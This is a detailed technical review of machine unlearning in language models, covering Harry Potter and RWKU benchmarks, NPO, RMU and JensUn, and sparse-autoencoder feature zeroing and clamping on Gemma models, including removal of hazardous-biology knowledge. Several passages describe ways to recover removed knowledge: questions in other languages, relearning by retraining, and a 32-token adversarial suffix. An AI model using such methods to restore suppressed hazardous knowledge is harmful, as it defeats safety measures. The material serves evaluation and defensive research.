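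Lynch and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, its familiarity with Harry Potter was close to the original model's. This is weaker evidence than a relearning test that leaves out the answers, because the excerpts contain facts from the books and the model may have learned some of them from scratch.

The model also became less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that the attempt to remove a fictional character also led the model to generate a false statement about a real author, that J.K. Rowling did not write the series.

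*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that questions in Russian easily elicited Harry Potter facts after unlearning. Lynch and colleagues averaged over many prompts, so the results needn't conflict, but someone looking for a particular fact needs only one leak. An auditor also needs to know how much a model could produce about Harry Potter without being trained on the books. For this baseline, *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses ICLM-7B, whose training data did not include them.

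### The methods that SAE studies use as rivals

Most later methods dispense with the generic labels. They minimise a loss with two parts, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, write as

L = λ_F L_F + λ_R L_R

L_F falls as the model forgets the forget set, L_R rises as it gets worse on the retain set, and the two λs set their relative weight. The methods differ mainly in their choice of L_F.

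*Gradient ascent* is the backwards training that Eldan and Russinovich rejected. It sets L_F = log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the text to be forgotten, and its pure form has no L_R. The loss has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when p is 1 percent and −13.8 when p is one in a million, so training keeps changing the model long after the text has become improbable.

*Gradient difference* uses the same L_F and adds ordinary training on the retain set.

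*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) slows down as forgetting proceeds. The formula given by Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, is equivalent to

L_F = log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the same text. As p approaches zero, so does the loss. With β = 0.5, the pressure to lower log p is only 18 percent of its initial strength by the time the text is a hundred times less likely than before. A variant, SimNPO, omits the comparison with p₀ and adjusts for the length of the text. Researchers often combine NPO, and gradient ascent too, with training on a retain set, as in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026).

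*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations. On the forget set, it trains the model to bring its vector h at a chosen layer close to cu, where u is a fixed random direction and c sets the strength:

L_F = ‖h − cu‖²

RMU penalises any departure from the original vectors on the retain set. Like clamping an SAE feature, it pushes the model's state along a direction, but RMU's direction has no meaning. RMU also changes the weights, so nobody can switch it off by deleting steering code.

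ELM, which *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) expands as *Erasure of Language Memory*, compares the model's predictions under two prompts, one presenting the writer as an expert on the subject and the other as a novice. It then trains the model to shift its normal predictions away from the expert's and towards the novice's. A further loss term keeps the output fluent.

### A benchmark of 200 famous people

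*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for making a language model forget real people. It covers the 200 people from a public ranking of fame whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, and its standard example is the novelist Stephen King. The experimenter receives the model, the person's name and a short description, but no forget set. Jin and colleagues therefore had the model write about the person and used that text as the forget set. This worked better than using Wikipedia passages, possibly because the model's own text was closer to what it had memorised.

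The benchmark has four kinds of test items, or probes:

- 3,268 fill-in-the-blank probes, which are sentences from the person's Wikipedia page with a fact missing.
- 2,879 direct questions about the person.
- 6,984 adversarial probes of nine types. Some ask in French, German or Spanish, some offer multiple choices, and some reverse the question so that the person is the answer.
- 11,379 neighbour probes about closely related subjects. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film.

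Jin and colleagues kept only the forget probes that Llama 3 8B could answer, so a failure after unlearning reflects a change in that model. The table gives their 2024 results for Llama 3 8B. They removed one person at a time and averaged the scores over 100 people. Scores measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100. An ideal method would lower the scores in the first three columns and leave the last at 90.7.

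| Method | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Training to refuse | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Instruction to forget | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Control vector | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 42.6 |

Training the model to answer "I do not know" removed most of what it knew as measured by direct questions, but the model could still complete most fill-in-the-blank prompts, so one kind of probe isn't enough. An instruction in the prompt did best on all three forget scores, but it leaves the weights unchanged and had much less effect on the smaller Phi-3 Mini.

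The control vector is the method most similar to an SAE edit. Jin and colleagues recorded the model's activations under "expert" and "novice" prompts, computed a direction representing the absence of the knowledge, and applied it while the model ran. This lowered the average score across all forget probes by 45 points, but it also lowered the neighbour score by 48. NPO lowered the forget score by 53 points and the neighbour score by 18. A single direction for everything an expert would know about a person evidently also includes a lot of knowledge about other subjects. SAE features are supposed to divide such directions more finely, and neighbour probes are a good test of whether they do.

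Removing many people at once was harder. In batches of 10 to 50, NPO could not both forget the targets and keep the rest, and gradient ascent began to wreck the model at 30 people. Both methods also tended to replace facts with wrong answers, as Eldan and Russinovich's method had done with Harry Potter.

### Better forgetting, and what it costs

In 2025, Singh and colleagues tested unlearning more strictly. They used a language model instead of word overlap to judge whether an answer was right, because they found that overlap agreed poorly with human judgement. They also asked each forget question in ten wordings, with and without unrelated questions and answers before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. On RWKU questions, this raised the measured knowledge after unlearning by 6 to 28 points, depending on the method.

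Their own method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea", using the Jensen-Shannon divergence as the loss. When the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 1 percent, this loss has a gradient of about 0.05 with respect to the model's output scores, compared with 1.98 for KL divergence, the usual loss for such training. The early updates are therefore small, which leaves the retain loss time to counteract side effects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after Singh and colleagues removed ten famous people at once from Phi-3 Mini. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the altered model's replies to the original's on general requests, with ties counting half.

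| Method | Forget: blanks | Forget: questions | Retain: blanks | Retain: questions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 78.6 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Gradient difference | 22.3 | 22.1 | 36.4 | 40.4 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 55.4 | 50.4 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 54.2 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 0.47 |
| JensUn | 16.3 | 6.1 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 0.52 |

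The forget columns use the strict rule and the retain columns use an average over wordings, so only changes within a column are meaningful. JensUn makes the model forget far more than NPO does, with slightly less damage. But the model still loses about 30 percent of its original accuracy on the retain questions, and this loss doesn't show up in its win rate or its MMLU score (63.2 percent, against 63.4 before). With 20 people instead of ten, the model could still answer 16.9 percent of the forget questions.

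To limit side effects, Dahal and colleagues select ten facts near each fact to be forgotten and train the model to keep them. They also tested this method on RWKU, but their main results concern single facts from Wikidata, a public database. On Llama 3 8B, the model's answers to direct questions no longer overlapped with the forgotten facts at all, while the score for other facts about the same subjects fell only from 0.728 to 0.698. NPO had little effect on reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject. Its forgetting score on them rose from 0.096 to only 0.209, where 1 is complete forgetting. A test that uses only direct questions, such as "Which prize did Einstein win?", would not detect this remaining knowledge.

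Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used a much gentler method, rewarding the model for answers that mention none of 50 terms associated with the person. They report that the model kept 98 percent of its usefulness on RWKU, but that unlearning was only 11 percent effective. The reward depends only on the words in an answer, so it doesn't directly train the model to forget the facts.

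### Whether real people come back

How well unlearning survives further training depends on both the method and the new text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that NPO-type methods generally resist retraining on the forgotten subject better, while RMU-type methods resist training on other subjects better. Singh and colleagues' results are consistent with the RMU finding, though their targets were historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the eruption of Krakatoa, rather than people. After further training on unrelated text, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 2 to 51 percent with gradient difference, but only from 12 to 14 percent with RMU and from 1 to 3 percent with a longer run of JensUn.

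In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) offer an explanation for such recoveries that resembles the problem of shared features. Working with Llama 3.1 8B and text on hazardous biology, they found the 50 directions along which the model's activations varied most. These directions mostly encoded common words and broad themes, and they also accounted for 36 percent of the variation on retained text. Within the range of directions they analysed, existing unlearning methods made 33 to 41 percent of their weight changes in these 50, and an attacker retraining the model made 34 percent there. The attacker therefore tends to undo the same changes that caused the side effects. Their own method weakens the most prominent directions before updating the weights, which cuts the share to about 6 percent.

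In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the weight change for forgetting that Paris is the capital of France overlapped by 84 percent with the change for forgetting another country's capital. The overlap with the change for the same fact in German or Spanish was about 50 percent, and in Russian it was weak. This may be why questions in Russian still drew out knowledge of Harry Potter.

Sondej and colleagues also ran a relearning test on real people. They removed ten RWKU targets at once from each of three models, then retrained the models on half of the passages used for unlearning and tested them on 164 fill-in-the-blank probes. The passages are about the same ten people, so they may contain some of the answers. After retraining, RepSelect still lowered the probability of the right answer at least four times as much as the best of five rival methods, which included gradient difference, NPO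 and RMU.

The comparison allowed each method to change the model's predictions on ordinary text only very slightly, and most methods other than RepSelect achieved almost nothing within that limit. In a further test on biology, they still did worse than RepSelect when the limit was loosened up to thirtyfold. However, the facts about the ten people did not disappear. In a separate comparison of RepSelect's variants on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, the correct answers still had an average probability of 23.8 percent per token after retraining with the version that Sondej and colleagues now recommend.

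## Zeroing Harry Potter features in Gemma 2 2B

Zeroing is the simplest SAE edit, and two small course projects have tried it on Harry Potter features in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's dictionaries of 16,384 features. Both found the features through Neuronpedia. One project zeroed a single feature at a time and reported that nearly all signs of familiarity with the books disappeared. The other zeroed hundreds of features at once and found one layer where this hurt the model's predictions of the first book more than its predictions of ordinary text. Both write-ups include enough numbers to check whether forgetting explains these results, and it is probably not the best explanation for much of the effect.

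### One feature at a time

The first was the final project for an introductory course on AI safety. Its author searched Neuronpedia for "Harry Potter" layer by layer and chose three of the features that came up. One was at layer 3, the earliest layer where a feature responded to the books. The others were at layer 20 and layer 25, the last layer (Gemma Scope numbers the 26 layers from 0).

The author measured forgetting by adapting Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity test. Their 300 prompts were not available online, so the author had an OpenAI model write more than 1,000 new ones. GPT-4 graded completions of up to 50 tokens. A completion scored 3 if it revealed names or details unique to the books, 2 if it brought up wizards or similar themes unprompted, 1 if it looked like a lucky guess, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average grade divided by 3. Eldan and Russinovich weighted their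 categories differently, so scores from the two studies aren't comparable.

The author measured general damage as the rise in loss on four kinds of text. Loss is easier to interpret as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 18 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. On web text, zeroing the layer 3 feature raised the loss from 2.44 to 2.93, which multiplied perplexity by e^0.49, or 1.63. The last four columns of the table give this factor for each kind of text, including the Pile, a large mixed collection.

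| Feature zeroed | Familiarity | Web text loss | Web text | Wikipedia | The Pile | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 | 1.63 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Layer 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 2.83 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Layer 25 | 0.012 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 1.95 | 1.38 | 1.34 |

Familiarity fell by 93 to 95 percent in every case. The author concluded that the choice of layer did not affect forgetting, and that edits to earlier layers did more general damage. The second conclusion fits the results on web text and the Pile, but on Wikipedia text the layer 3 edit did the least damage and the layer 20 edit the most.

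The starting score was only 0.177, an average grade of about 0.5 out of 3, so fewer than one completion in five can have revealed anything unique to the books. The author acknowledges that the model's responses were poor. The test also cannot distinguish a model that doesn't know the books from one that writes nonsense, because both score zero.

Perplexity on computer code rose by 31 to 38 percent. Code rarely mentions Harry Potter, so this increase suggests that the edits affected more than the model's knowledge of him.

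The uniform drop in familiarity, 95 percent after an edit at layer 20, is also surprising given the results from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs. Its unlearning test clamps features on hazardous biology. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for layer 19 of the same model scored near zero on it, whatever their size, suggesting that late edits had little effect there.

There is a plausible explanation for layer 25. According to Neuronpedia, the words this feature promotes most include "Harry", "Hogwarts", "Potter", "Hermione" and "Dumbledore". Layer 25 is the last layer, so its features act directly on the choice of the next word, and zeroing this one lowers the scores of the words GPT-4 checked for. The model could have retrieved all its information about the books in earlier layers and only become less likely to output the names.

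### The Prince Harry feature

Neuronpedia labels the layer 3 feature as covering names and references to Meghan Markle and Prince Harry. The project's author noticed this but chose the feature anyway because it also responded strongly to "potter" and to phrases about Harry Potter.

This looks like a feature for the name Harry, although its label mentions only one person with that name, so neither description seems quite right. The six words it promotes most are spellings of "Harry", the next three are spellings of "Potter", and the tenth is "Truman".

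A feature this broad makes sense so early in the model. A language model's vector for a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector for "Harry" in "Harry Potter" can't use the surname. Unless the earlier text contains a clue, such as a mention of wizards or the royal family, the model can't determine which Harry is meant. Even with a clue, it has had only four layers to use it.

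Features at other layers fit this account. Neuronpedia lists a layer 0 feature for mentions of the name "Harry". A layer 10 feature, which Neuronpedia labels as relating to Harry Potter and elements of the series, promotes "Hogwarts", "Hermione" and "Dumbledore". A layer 16 feature has a label about celebrities, and Neuronpedia's examples are again Meghan Markle and Prince Harry. The labels may be imprecise, but Harry Potter and Prince Harry do seem to have separate features by the middle of the network. The layer 10 feature would have been a more specific target, though it also promotes "Jedi", so it may overlap with other fantasy and science fiction.

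An experimenter who edits the layer 3 feature should therefore test what the model knows about other people called Harry. The test could ask whom Prince Harry married, who his brother is, and which office Harry Truman held. Repeating the questions about the prince with "the Duke of Sussex" in place of his name would help show what the edit damaged. If the model failed only when the question contained "Harry", the edit would have impaired its processing of the name but not its knowledge of the prince.

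The project did not test whether zeroing a feature makes the model forget a living person. An experimenter zeroed a feature that supposedly represents Prince Harry, but nobody checked whether the model could still identify him.

Some of the project's prompts were meant to hint at the books without naming Harry, for example by mentioning Ron and Hermione or a three-headed dog. Scoring these separately could have provided a second check on whether familiarity depended on the layer 3 feature, which has no obvious reason to fire on them, at least until the model itself writes "Harry". If familiarity fell just as far on these prompts as on those that name him, general damage would be the likelier cause.

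### Hundreds of features at once

In *Machine Unlearning Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Belaguppa Manjunath and Sri Harsha P (2025) used Neuronpedia to find the features most active on prompts such as "Who is Harry Potter?" and "Describe a Quidditch match at Hogwarts". This gave them 439 features at layer 0, 180 at layer 12 and 200 at layer 25. They edited one layer at a time, setting all of its selected features to zero and passing the SAE's altered copy of the layer's activation vector to the rest of the model.

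They then measured perplexity on up to 1,000 samples each from WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and the first Harry Potter book. The last two columns show perplexity as a multiple of the value they reported for the unaltered model.

| Layer | Features zeroed | WikiText | Book | WikiText ratio | Book ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.9 | 26.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 439 | 283.5 | 243.6 | 15.8 | 9.0 |
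| 12 | 180 | 53.0 | 137.6 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 200 | 38.5 | 46.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

At layer 12, the edit hurt the model's predictions of the Harry Potter book more than its predictions of Wikipedia text. At the other two layers, it hurt the Wikipedia predictions more. The ratios were almost the same when all references to Harry Potter were removed from WikiText, presumably because there were few to begin with.

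According to the write-up, the baseline perplexities for the unaltered model come from "typical" performance, so they may not have been measured on the same samples. If they are wrong, every ratio in the table is wrong too.

Comparing the two texts at the same layer partly avoids the problem. The book's perplexity is 2.6 times WikiText's at layer 12, against 1.2 times at layer 25 and 0.9 times at layer 0. If the layer 12 edit had raised both perplexities by the same factor, the ratio would also be 2.6 in the unaltered model, but the reported baseline ratio is 1.5. The effect at layer 12 is therefore probably real, although its size is uncertain.

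But unlike an encyclopaedia, the book is also fiction, full of dialogue, and set in a school. Zeroing features for any of these would raise the book's perplexity more than WikiText's. The SAEs' reconstruction errors also vary with the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting their SAEs did the least harm on mathematics problems and the most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. A better comparison would be another children's novel set in a boarding school, ideally with magic. Even then, perplexity averages over every word of a novel, and most of those words don't test whether the model knows the plot.

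Zeroing the features at layer 12 tripled perplexity on ordinary text, which means the probability of the correct next token fell, on average, to a third of what it had been. Belaguppa Manjunath and Sri Harsha P call layer 12 the best choice and describe its side effects as minimal, but an increase this large is hard to call minimal.

The sample outputs show the damage more directly. After the layer 0 edit, the model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" with a string of HTML tags, and it answered a question about healthy eating by repeating the word "a". After the layer 12 edit, it gave a correct but repetitive answer about diet, and it still described Harry Potter as a fictional character in novels by a British author before repeating itself. After the layer 25 edit, it recommended reading the books and began to give the title of the first one. So even after the edit at the most successful layer,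 the model still gave the most basic fact about Harry Potter.

### How tournaments and mirrors got onto the list

The write-up explains three of the 439 features at layer 0. One responds to sports tournaments, and the researchers suggest that Quidditch, the wizards' sport, could trigger it. Another responds to faculty members and academic staff, a group that includes Dumbledore, a headmaster. The third responds to mirrors, and the first book includes the magical Mirror of Erised.

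All three can be highly active on Harry Potter prompts without being specific to Harry Potter. Choosing features only by their activation on the target can't exclude them, because it doesn't take into account what else activates them. The prompts would also activate features for questions, for instructions such as "describe", and for English grammar. If some of these were among the 439, they would help explain why the model could no longer write about food.

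Features at other layers are similarly general. Neuronpedia lists a layer 6 feature for mirrors, and the ten words this feature promotes most are all forms of "mirror". It also lists a layer 12 feature for sports competitions that promotes "tournament", "postseason" and "playoff". None of the words listed for that feature come from the Harry Potter books. Zeroing features like these would affect text about optics or tennis.

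The usual remedy is a retain set, but a simple frequency limit would not be enough here. The 1 percent limit that Farrell and colleagues use would rule out features for common grammar, but the layer 6 mirror feature fires on only 0.060 percent of tokens, exactly as often as the layer 3 feature for "Harry". A frequency limit therefore could not separate the two, and both would pass even a limit of 0.1 percent.

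Comparing how often a feature fires on the two sets of text works better, and Muhamed and colleagues use the ratio of the two rates. In an invented example, a mirror feature fires on 0.12 percent of tokens in the books and 0.06 percent elsewhere, while a Hogwarts feature fires on 2 percent and 0.01 percent. The ratios are 2 and 200, so only the Hogwarts feature is selected. But if the forget set contained only the chapter about the Mirror of Erised, the mirror feature would have a high ratio too.

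Zeroing the features on the list could also affect what the model says about tennis championships, university departments and how mirrors work, so an experimenter should test it on those topics. The project's three unrelated prompts were instead about the Roman Empire, a healthy diet and a typical day in a city.

### How much of the damage is copying error

The second project fed the SAE's edited reconstruction to the rest of the model without adding back the reconstruction error at any token. According to its write-up, the first project spliced the SAE into the model. The write-up leaves out whether the project added the error back, but judging from the reported numbers, it probably didn't.

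The argument is clearest at layer 25. No later layer passes information between tokens, so zeroing a feature there can change the model's predictions only at the tokens where it fires. This feature fires on 0.198 percent of tokens in Neuronpedia's sample of the Pile. Wiping out the model's entire vector would raise its loss to about 12.4, the level of blind guessing. Suppose that zeroing the single feature did that much harm every time. The average loss on the Pile, which started at 2.07, would then rise by

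0.00198 × (12.4 − 2.07) ≈ 0.02

The project measured a rise of 0.32, and at least 0.30 of it must have come from something other than the missing feature. Copying error is the obvious candidate, since it affects every token.

Published figures for Gemma Scope's copying error are smaller than this. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a loss of 2.94 without the SAE and 3.05 with it, a rise of 0.11. For other layers, Lieberum and colleagues publish curves instead of exact values. As a rough guide, Neuronpedia reports rises of 0.03 at layer 9 and 0.12 at layer 31 of the larger Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers.

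The next table uses these figures to estimate how much of the damage was copying error. Layer 9 of the larger model stands in for layer 3 of the smaller one, and layer 31 stands in for layer 20.

| Edit | Text | Rise in loss | Published copying error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project, layer 3 | The Pile | 0.47 | 0.03 | 6% |
| First project, layer 20 | The Pile | 0.35 | 0.12 | 34% |
| Second project, layer 12 | WikiText | 1.08 | 0.11 | 10% |
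| Second project, layer 12 | Book | 1.63 | 0.11 | 7% |

These shares are probably far too low for the first project. The layer 3 feature fires on six tokens in 10,000, so zeroing it seems unlikely to cause most of a 60 percent rise in perplexity on the Pile.

The first project's copying error may have exceeded the published figures partly because of the special token that marks the start of a text. Lieberum and colleagues left this token out when they trained their SAEs and masked it when they measured the loss. An experimenter who inserts an SAE at every position also replaces this token's vector, which the SAE was never trained to copy. Later tokens can then pick up the error through the remaining layers. This could have added to the damage at layers 3 and 20, but hardly at layer 25, the last layer.

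The second project may also have put its SAEs in the wrong place. According to its write-up, the researchers inserted each SAE where the vector enters a layer, but Lieberum and colleagues trained these SAEs on the vector that leaves it. If the code matches this description, the project applied every SAE one layer too early. The mismatch would be worst at layer 0, where the incoming vector is only the model's stored entry for each token. Much of the sixteenfold rise in perplexity there could come from giving the SAE a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Belaguppa Manjunath and Sri Harsha P interpret the rise as a sign that early features are especially entangled, but it is weak evidence for that.

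A comparison of the two projects also suggests that most of the damage came from inserting the SAE, since zeroing many more features made little difference. At layer 25, zeroing one feature multiplied perplexity on Wikipedia text by 1.95 in the first project, and zeroing 200 multiplied it by 2.15 in the second. The comparison is rough because the projects used different samples and inserted the SAE in different places.

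### The missing controls

Neither project reports a run with the SAE in place and nothing zeroed. Such a run would have settled most of these questions, because it would contain the same copying error and placement mistakes. For the first project, the familiarity score from this run would matter most, because it would show how much of the drop from 0.177 to 0.02 came from inserting the SAE rather than from zeroing the features.

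Neither project reports the effect of zeroing random features instead. A fair comparison couldn't draw these uniformly from the whole dictionary, because most features are inactive at any given token. At layer 12, only about 80 of the 16,384 features fire on an average token, so a random set of 180 would include, on average, fewer than one active feature per token. Zeroing them would do little, and almost any set chosen for high activation would seem to have a large effect by comparison. Farrell and colleagues handled this better in their biology experiments by drawing random features from those active on the same prompt. For Harry Potter, the random features would also have to match the chosen ones in how often and how strongly they fire on ordinary text.

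## Negative and conditional clamping, as tested on hazardous biology

Researchers developed negative and conditional clamping to remove topics rather than people, and tested them mainly on hazardous biology. The usual test is WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Such a topic is probably easier to remove than a person. Text about it tends to be technical throughout, so its features have many chances to fire, whereas a question about a person may contain the name only once. Public dictionaries also have many features for biology but none for most people. Still, these experiments had better controls than the Harry Potter projects. They also tested whether a feature has to go below zero and how to avoid affecting the model's handling of unrelated text, which those projects left open.

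### One feature at values from 0 to −200

Farrell and colleagues started with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder they had trained on layer 9 of Gemma 2B, an older Google model with 18 layers. The feature responds to evolution, natural selection and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 on the biology dataset, compared with 2.6 on a same-sized sample of web text. They tested the feature on one question that the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99, setting it to lower and lower values wherever it fired.

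| Feature set to | Effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change |
| 0 to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability starts to move to one of the wrong options |
| −18 to −20 | The wrong option has a probability above 0.99 |
| Below −20 | The answer stays wrong, and the loss on web text grows, though it remains low |

Accuracy on unrelated questions did not drop at any value down to −30.

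Zeroing a feature removes exactly what it contributes. Even at the highest activation recorded, 10.88, clamping to −18 moves the vector 2.7 times as far as zeroing does, and the ratio is larger at weaker activations. The clamp must therefore do more than remove the feature's contribution. Perhaps other features help supply the answer, and a strong push in the opposite direction cancels them out. Or perhaps the push takes the vector so far from anything the model normally produces that the later layers can't process it properly.

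Farrell and colleagues tested whether clamping several features works through general disruption. They kept the chosen features as triggers, but whenever one fired, they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text, so the direction of the change mattered. In the older model, random directions worked as well as the real ones. The biology features there seem to have served mainly to signal when to intervene, and almost any large disturbance would then spoil the answer.

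Clamping the single feature made the model certain of one wrong option, which also doesn't look like ignorance. The clamp changed the answer in 19 of the 24 possible orderings of the options. For other features and questions, it changed the answer in anywhere from 2 to all 24 orderings. If a model were made to forget a person this way, it might give a false birthplace when the question is asked in one form and the true one when it is asked in another.

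### Ten features, fifty features and RMU

One feature covers only a few questions, so Farrell and colleagues then tested sets of 10, 20 and 50 features at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They chose the features with their frequency method and its 1 percent limit, using hazardous biology text as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. Ten features gave the best results. For the same amount of forgetting, sets of 20 and 50 increased the loss on web text more, although accuracy on unrelated questions showed no clear pattern.

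Farrell and colleagues compared these edits with RMU, the fine-tuning method that pushes activations towards a random direction. Both methods could remove a similar amount of knowledge. Clamping raised the loss on web text less than RMU did, but it reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more, possibly because some of the selected features respond to the style of exam questions as well as to biology. Those features would fire often on a history exam but rarely on web text. In another experiment, they added a step to filter out features related to multiple choice.

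That experiment selected features by their effect on the answer. Let m be the model's score for the right option minus the average score of the wrong ones. For each feature, they estimated the contribution to this margin as

contribution ≈ z × (gradient of m · d)

where z is the activation and d the decoder direction. They took the 20 features with the highest values for each question, checked whether clamping them to −20 changed the answer, and discarded those that spoiled too many unrelated answers. On the older model, this gave slightly fewer side effects than selection by frequency. It doesn't need a forget set, which could help with a person about whom there is little text. But it can overfit, because it may find features that matter only for the particular questions used in the search.

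A model can also sometimes pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. The older model answered 172 questions correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, and for 39 of them it did so even with the question removed. Some options, such as "All of the above", are easy to guess. Multiple-choice questions about a person would need the same check, since a model that can answer them without seeing the question may not know anything about the person.

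### The dispute over zeroing

Farrell and colleagues concluded that zeroing features is ineffective and that clamping them to negative values is necessary. In *LLM Neurosurgeon*, however, Patil, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported success with zeroing. Arthur Conmy is an author of both papers.

Patil and colleagues wanted to stop the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B from giving opinions on religion and politics. They had a language model write pairs of sentences with and without the topic, scored features by how often they fired on each, and set the selected features to zero while the model ran. Gemini 2.0 graded the replies on whether they avoided the topic and made sense. The edited model did better on both counts than a model that had only been given instructions, including on prompts designed to draw out sensitive content. Its answers on mathematics, science and history remained good. A sparse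 autoencoder at layer 9 gave the best results.

There are at least three possible explanations for the conflict.

The case against zeroing rests on a single feature and a single question. Patil and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, and if a topic is spread over many features, zeroing all of them should have more effect than zeroing one. The earlier Einstein example fits this, since removing one feature left three quarters of the signal. But removing a few more may not be enough. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from training text that warned against it. Zeroing four features during generation left the rate of this behaviour at 88 percent. The paper's explanation is that the association was spread over several features and pathways. However, strengthening the four features two or five times had no significant effect either,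 so the model may not have relied on them.

Another possible explanation, error in the SAE's copy of the activations, is unlikely. Patil and colleagues changed the features before the SAE rebuilt the vector, so if the rebuilt vector replaced the original, it also lacked whatever the SAE had failed to capture. But at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia lists a rise in loss of only 0.03, or 3 percent in perplexity, and a badly damaged model would not have kept giving good answers about history. Copying error can be much larger. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the activations of Gemma 2 2B's instruction-tuned version with an SAE's copy and clamped nothing, loss rose by 0.89, which multiplies perplexity by 2.4. Their single-feature clamps added only a tiny fraction of that, so they had almost certainly edited the original vector.

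The difference between the tests is probably the most important explanation. A multiple-choice question displays the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. In free text, the model has to bring up the topic itself, and making the relevant words modestly less likely may be enough to prevent this. The model can also avoid giving an opinion about an election while retaining all its knowledge of it. The grading rewarded this avoidance, so it didn't test whether any knowledge had gone. *Learning from Negative Examples* shows that zeroing can fail in generated text too, so the test format can't be the whole explanation.

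The two main experiments also differ in model size, subject and method of selection. An experimenter could separate these causes by zeroing 1, 10 and 100 features in the same model, adding the reconstruction error back, and asking for the same facts in both formats. If the target were a person, zeroing might well stop the model from generating the name but leave it able to choose the right biography from a list of four.

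### Clamping a feature for refusal

In 2025, Khoriaty and colleagues tried to reduce the damage to harmless text by clamping less often. They used layer 7 of the base version of Gemma 2 2B and selected features more strictly, keeping only those that fired on no more than about 0.01 percent of tokens in a retain set of harmless biology.

Their simpler method is called Clamp Prime. At each token, it works as follows:

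1. Encode the vector to get the feature activations.
2. Check each of the selected features (five in the best version) against a small positive threshold.
3. Set any feature above the threshold to −300, and leave the others unchanged.

The other method, Refusal Clamp, uses the selected features only as triggers:

1. Encode the vector.
2. Check whether any of the ten selected features exceeds 0.05.
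3. If so, set one separate feature, which Neuronpedia labels as related to refusal, to −500.

Khoriaty and colleagues introduced the threshold because they found that activations were rarely exactly zero. This is surprising because a JumpReLU dictionary is designed to set most activations to zero at every token.

The sign of the refusal clamp is also puzzling, because a large negative value should make the model less inclined to refuse if the feature's label is right. The method more likely works by disrupting the model, and a small attack experiment is consistent with this. The researchers searched for a 32-token string that would make the model answer one test question correctly when added to it. Under this attack, the original model produced related content, while the clamped model and the RMU model produced only gibberish.

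To compare the methods, Khoriaty and colleagues combined forgetting and retention in one score:

score = G × (1 − B)

G is the share of its accuracy on general questions that the model retains, and B is the share it retains on the biology questions, both calculated after subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing. A perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Biology questions | General questions | Score |
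|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest score, but only because extra forgetting can offset lost ability in the scoring formula. Refusal Clamp kept 88 percent of the model's general accuracy above guessing, Clamp Prime kept 93 percent, and RMU kept all of it. Later work requires methods to keep 99 percent, and of these three only RMU would qualify.

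Both clamping methods have the advantage that anyone can read the complete edit, which fits in a 4-kilobyte file. The Refusal Clamp file includes features labelled as concerning mental health during the pandemic, safety rules in public places and cybersecurity threats. Any one of its ten features is enough to trigger the clamp, so a question about anxiety during lockdown could set it off. A similar list for making a model forget a scientist might include features for a university or a prize, and any question about either could then produce a damaged answer.

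### Testing the whole query before clamping

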